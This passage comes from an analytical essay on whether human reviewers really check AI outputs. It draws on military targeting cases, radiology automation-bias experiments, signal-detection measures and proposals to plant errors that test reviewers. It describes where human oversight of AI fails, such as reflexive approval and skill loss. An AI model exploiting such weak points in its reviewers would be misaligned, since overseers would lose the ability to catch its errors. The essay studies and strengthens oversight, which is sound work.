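In the Minab and ship cases, the suspected fault arose before the approval stage. An auditor who counted sign-offs could find a human approval at every required step in both cases. The checks in the last column below are inferences from each case.

| Case | What a count of approvals would include | Where the known or suspected fault lay | A check that could reach it |
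|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and Tornado | A trained crew's decision to fire | Software classification, missing communications and training | Drills in which friendly aircraft fail to identify themselves |
| Lavender | An officer's approval of each target | A review that mostly confirmed the target's sex, by the officers' account | Seeded errors, and a log of the files opened |
| Minab | One approval among about 1,000 | An outdated record of the site | The age of the newest evidence that each target is military |
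| Chinese ship | An analyst's report and commanders' orders | A chatbot's conclusion about the cargo | Tracing each important claim back to an original document |

The age of the evidence would be fairly easy to measure. Before a campaign, an armed force could report the share of its targets that someone had confirmed from recent images or other sources within, say, the last 30 days. A low share would be a warning even if officers later approved every target carefully.

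Keating reports that after Minab, Palantir changed Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. Central Command also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. These changes address the right stage, but if the relevant note sits in a tool that the software can't read, a second automated check of the official database will confirm the same mistake. The military could test for this by running the new process on old files for sites that have since become schools or clinics, and counting how many of those sites it removes.

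### When human judgement stops an attack

The best-known case for keeping a person involved is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre in September 1983. The computers indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov had minutes to judge the warning. He decided it was false because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He was right; the satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

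Petrov had a second source of evidence, an understanding of the system's weaknesses and the willingness to contradict it, all of which the approvers in the other cases lacked. His case is good evidence that a person can prevent a catastrophe that an automatic response might have caused. But it is a single case, so it cannot show how often officers in that position would judge correctly. Petrov later put the odds that the alarm was false at about even.

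His job was to assess a warning before it reached the people who could order an attack, so a count of launch approvals would not have included him. The officials who re-examined the report on the Chinese ship did similar work. Both cases support human judgement at the analysis stage at least as much as at the final sign-off.

Defenders of AI targeting tools argue that faster software can leave people more time for such judgement, which is possible in principle. For example, a team with 80 working hours a day can process 20 targets if each takes three hours to research and one hour to review. Suppose software then cuts the research to six minutes per target. The team can spend almost four hours reviewing each target if the commander still wants 20 a day, but only six minutes if the commander wants 400.

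The software is the same in both cases, and the commander's demand determines how carefully people can review its output. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that forces currently use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. An armed force that claims the opposite could publish its median review time per target before and after it adopted the software. Extra time would help only if reviewers used it to check evidence from outside the software, as Petrov did when he considered that ground radar had detected nothing.

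## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

After a wrongful attack, investigators have to work out what a careful officer could have noticed. An experimenter who chooses the cases knows beforehand which of the machine's outputs are wrong, and so can classify every decision. Rejecting a wrong output is a hit, approving one is a miss, and rejecting a correct output is a false alarm. The override rate combines hits and false alarms.

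### Good judgement and readiness to reject

Psychologists analyse these counts with signal detection theory, which measures two qualities of a reviewer separately. Sensitivity (d′), which also appears in the ResQu model, is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion (c) is how much evidence of a fault the reviewer needs before rejecting an output. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the theory to language models that check AI recommendations. It points out that such a model's accuracy can change because of a change in either sensitivity or the criterion, and that the two call for opposite remedies.

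If H is the share of wrong outputs rejected, F is the share of right outputs rejected, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A reviewer with a lower c rejects more readily. Suppose the bank mixes 10 wrongful account freezes with 90 correct ones and gives the same 100 files to four employees.

| Employee | Wrong freezes rejected (of 10) | Right freezes rejected (of 90) | Override rate | d′ | c |
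|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 8 | 9 | 17% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Dev | 8 | 36 | 44% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Eva | 6 | 3 | 9% | 2.09 | 0.79 |
| Finn | 2 | 15 | 17% | 0.13 | 0.90 |

Carla and Dev catch the same number of wrongful freezes, so a test that counted only catches would give them the same score. Dev does so by rejecting almost every freeze that looks slightly odd, including 36 correct ones. Eva can tell correct freezes from wrongful ones about as well as Carla but wants more proof before rejecting one. Finn has the same override rate as Carla but can barely tell correct freezes from wrongful ones.

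Telling Eva to reject freezes more readily might be enough to bring her results close to Carla's. The same advice would only make Finn reject more freezes of both kinds, because Finn lacks knowledge or information about the accounts.

However, ten planted errors are too few to rank individuals. An employee who catches eight of ten could have a true catch rate between about 44% and 97%, so the difference between Carla and Eva may be luck.

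The planted errors should also include both false alarms and missed problems. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, gave six radiologists sham AI results for 90 chest X-rays. Eight of the results flagged a problem that wasn't there, and four missed a real one. The bank's test includes only false alarms, because its employees never see the accounts that the software didn't flag.

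### Radiologists and wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram they saw a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

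| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers made errors more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But the experiment did not compare either correct or incorrect suggestions with unaided reading, so part of each accuracy gap between the two may be due to correct suggestions helping readers.

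A later experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), did include unaided readings. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. Where the AI had marked a harmless structure, inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans as normal without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal both times. This suggests that experience can completely protect readers from being misled by the AI's false marks, but each group gave only 30 such ratings.

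Experience protected readers less when the AI missed something. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 cases unaided, then the same cases with a commercial AI tool six weeks later. For cancers the tool failed to mark, the median share that readers found fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026).

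The tool also marked suspicious areas in some healthy women. The readers cleared 39% of these cases with the tool, compared with 21% without it, even though its marks were wrong. They therefore flagged fewer women when using the tool, whether or not the women had cancer. Part of the change looks like a stricter criterion for flagging a case rather than a reduced ability to see cancers. The eye-tracking results fit this explanation fairly well, because the readers' gaze changed only slightly on the missed cancers, from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second. The unaided round always came first, so the tool may not explain the whole difference.

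Wrong advice from people can also mislead reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. The bank's employees might therefore be about as likely to approve a mistake if a senior analyst replaced the software.

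AI support can still improve radiologists' average accuracy. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), twelve radiologists who read examinations from 150 women, half of them with breast cancer, detected cancer more accurately with AI support, although neither average sensitivity nor average specificity clearly differed on its own. AI advice can help in most cases and still do a lot of damage in the few where it is wrong.

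### Friend or foe?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested automation bias in a national security setting with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm (*algorithm aversion*). Those with a little more knowledge and experience relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. The survey compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show how individuals change as they learn. If they do follow this pattern, a short introductory course could do harm by making people confident before they know where the system fails.

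In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately.

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' military education and training with AI may explain this, but say they can't prove it. People who choose a military academy may differ from others before any training. The cadets also took the survey in May 2025, about two years after the public did, by which time most people had more experience of AI and its mistakes. The task was also very different from identifying aircraft in a Patriot battery with a minute to decide, since the cadets were taking a 12-minute survey for a little course credit.

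### Whether the pair beats the better partner

A reviewer may catch some errors and still make the final result worse by rejecting good outputs. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks went better. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower the result when the AI was better. This also happened in the ResQu experiments, where weak inspectors kept overruling a strong classifier.

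A trial in Sánchez's review shows the same pattern with a language model. Fifty physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4, so AI will outperform people on more tasks than it did when researchers ran these experiments. Unless people become better at judging when to defer, people working with AI will probably do worse than the AI alone more often.

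That would be a poor reason to abandon oversight altogether, because beating both partners is the hardest thing anyone could ask of it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, present a framework that came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks, and they judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Oversight can do this in three ways, each more demanding than the last:

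- **Handover:** a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence.
- **Error detection:** a person notices inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them.
- **Synergy:** a person intervenes on bad outputs and trusts good ones, up to the point where the pair does better than either alone.

A reviewer can fail the meta-analysis's test for synergy and still reduce harm. Suppose the bank's software recommends 100 freezes, five of them wrong. An employee stops three of the five but also rejects four correct freezes, so the pair makes six mistakes, one more than the software alone. But if a wrongful freeze does ten times as much harm as leaving a fraudulent account open, the total harm falls from 50 units to 24.

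Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. Real-time overseers correct single outputs, systemic overseers look for patterns across many cases and redesign or retrain the system, and compliance overseers enforge legal and contractual duties. The experiments above concern only real-time overseers, who can't catch everything. Sánchez gives the example of software for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone independently tested it. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. An analyst with all the records can discover this, but a doctor who sees one alert at a time can't easily do so. An experiment that planted errors in individual doctors' work would therefore not have tested the people best placed to find the problem.

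### Three measures of control in one experiment

Catching errors is only one part of meaningful human control. In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (2025), Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues at TNO, the Dutch research organisation, tried to measure several parts at once in a task with morally difficult decisions.

In February 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, 21 people without medical training played a hospital doctor in a simulation. In each round, 16 patients arrived, and the player sent each one to intensive care (three beds), a ward (six beds) or home. Everyone played the first round alone. In the other three rounds, software either advised the player, shared the patients with them or made every decision itself, using guidelines and a model of the player's own values.

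| Component of control | How the researchers measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Players rated their control and their contentment with four of the decisions | No significant difference between rounds |
| Normative | Share of decisions that a medical expert judged to comply with ethical guidelines | 54% overall, highest when players and software shared the patients |
| Moral | Match between the decisions and the player's stated views on age, gender, marital status and profession | Close to zero in every round |

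Compliance scores were better when players received advice or shared the work than when the software decided everything, but players did not rate themselves as significantly more in control. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in these ratings. According to the paper's abstract, players with a direct role "were able to exercise more control", a claim that the compliance scores support better than the self-ratings do.

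Van den Bosch and colleagues regard the measures as complementary, so we should expect some disagreement. For example, a person can feel in control and still break the guidelines. But if the measures capture different things, they can't validate each other, so each needs its own evidence. Comparing players would help most, to see whether those who felt more in control also followed the guidelines more often, but the paper compares only the averages for each round.

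The measure of moral control probably failed, because the average score was only −0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1 even when the software made every decision with the player's own values built in. If the measure can't detect values that designers deliberately put into a system, it is unlikely to detect a person's influence. The researchers blame asking people directly how much each factor should count, which they think prompted too little reflection.

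Compliance has a different weakness, because the expert judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were left. A player who kept the last intensive-care bed for someone sicker might be marked as breaking the guidelines despite saving more lives. And a player who copied good advice would score as well as one who had thought about every patient. The researchers also call compliance a weak measure, because a team can follow the rules by coincidence.

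### Whether overseeing AI wears down skill

People may get worse at catching errors the longer they work with AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", because a user whose agent does the work has fewer occasions to look for evidence or weigh alternatives, and gradually loses the knowledge needed to judge the result. The argument extends the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operator is for when it fails.

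Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train models partly on people's responses, so careless approvals could lead the next agent to produce poor work.

The claim combines a short-term loss of attention with a long-term loss of skill. There is fairly strong evidence for the loss of attention, including the finding that the testers caught fewer dangerous commands after answering many prompts. The evidence for the loss of skill is thin. Sánchez searched four medical databases in the summer of 2026 and found only one study that directly measured how doctors performed without AI after using it routinely.

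That study followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out suspicious growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 procedures they did without the software. The difference is large enough to matter to patients, but the researchers did not assign doctors to use the software at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of it. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts. The doctors were using an aid rather than supervising an agent, and the two might affect skill differently.

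In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even though many rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising failed instruments. The results suggested that pilots who actively supervised the automation kept these mental skills better. If so, active oversight may help counter the loss of skill that passive oversight causes, which is a more hopeful conclusion than Mitchell and colleagues' slogan.

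Training alone may not be enough for reviewers to catch an AI's errors. In another trial in Sánchez's review, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in friction that makes users stop and think, and organisations to rotate overseers, teach them to recognise fatigue and help them keep their professional skills. These proposals are sensible, but their position paper doesn't test them. Sánchez suggests checking doctors' unaided skill as a safety indicator. The bank could check its employees' skill by having them judge one file in 20 before they see the software's recommendation. This would give them practice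 and show within a few months whether they were getting worse.

### Rare errors and high stakes

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than it would be in practice. Its suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms in the 2023 study and 28 of 60 in the 2026 one. In an ordinary North American screening programme, about 0.4% of women have cancer, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), which quotes the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe. Even if AI cleared half of all examinations and left every cancer in the other half, the share in that half would be only 0.8%.

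People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe's group, people searching pictures for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one in 100 did. Later work linked this mostly to a shift in people's decision criterion, with those who rarely find anything becoming quicker to answer that nothing is there. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that adding extra cancers to a radiologist's list may subconsciously shift their threshold, which would be the same effect in reverse. A laboratory test full of errors may therefore overstate what share of errors a reviewer would catch at work.

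Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Participants in a laboratory study may soon notice that the AI is often wrong and start to check it, whereas the bank's employees may see nothing wrong for weeks.

However, real stakes may make reviewers more careful. A radiologist reading a current patient's scan has more reason to be careful than a volunteer reading an old one. Colleagues, second readings and further tests can also catch errors that one person missed. Nobody can predict which of these influences will be stronger.

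A Swedish trial gives some idea of the overall effect of AI support in breast screening. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers found between screenings, many of which were probably missed earlier, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76).

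The laboratory results were therefore a bad guide to whether AI would harm screening overall, but they could still be right about how often radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. The Swedish trial measured how well radiologists and AI performed together, which can improve even if the radiologists rarely correct the AI, provided the AI is good enough. The overall result matters most for finding cancers, but a hospital that presents its radiologists as a safeguard against AI errors also needs to know how often they catch those errors.

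### Testing reviewers on the job

The most direct way to get that figure is to plant errors in real work. Airports have long done something similar by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. Hsu and colleagues suggest a version for financial firms called *habituation testing*. From time to time, the firm inserts a proposed action that is materially wrong, records whether the reviewer approves it, and intercepts it before it takes effect.

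Hsu and colleagues would combine the catch rate with evidence from the approval log: the distribution of approval times, the shares of proposals that reviewers edit and reject, and whether the screen names the specific account or file that an action will affect. If the records show that reviewers approve reflexively, the researchers would move the agent from the tier where a person must approve every material action to the next tier, where it handles whole tasks and asks for help when uncertain.

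Attaching a consequence to the evidence is better than asking managers to review some indicators. But the new label could be too generous, because an agent built to wait for approval at every step may be unable to recognise when it needs help. The firm would then get credit for a second safeguard that doesn't exist. It would be safer to give the agent no tier until someone tests how it behaves when uncertain.

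Without planted errors, approval logs are weak evidence of careless reviewing. After studying reviewers of AI-written code, Yu and colleagues recommend flagging long runs of approvals for a second look, rotating reviewers, and showing them how their approval rates change alongside data on later defects. But if software is wrong in one case in 100, a perfect reviewer has a 37% chance of approving 100 cases in a row. A long run therefore justifies a closer look, but not discipline. Approving three planted errors during that run would be much stronger evidence against the reviewer.

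Planting errors too often would teach reviewers to expect them, but planting them rarely makes it slow to measure how well each reviewer performs. Suppose the bank plants one wrongful freeze in every 200 files and each employee handles 100 files a day. An employee would need 100 working days to see 50 planted errors, and even then a catch rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Ten employees together would see 50 in ten days, so the bank could measure the team's performance much sooner than it could identify which members need help.

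The planted errors must also resemble the software's real errors. An employee may easily spot a mistaken freeze on an account that shows only a salary and rent, but miss one on an account whose legitimate activity looks like fraud to both software and people. The bank could reuse mistakes that customers' complaints have exposed, but these leave out mistakes that nobody has noticed.

Catch rates would also improve calculations of how much review an AI agent needs. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 750 questions about patients' records and looked for the cheapest division of work with human reviewers that would reach a chosen level of reliability. Working alone, two agents were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time. To reach 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first agent's cases and 29.6% of the second's. As with the Human Agency Scale, the larger share shows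 that the first agent needed more help, not that people had more control. The method uses a model of the human reviewer, so a hospital that assumed its reviewers would correct every mistake in the cases they reviewed could set the share far too low.
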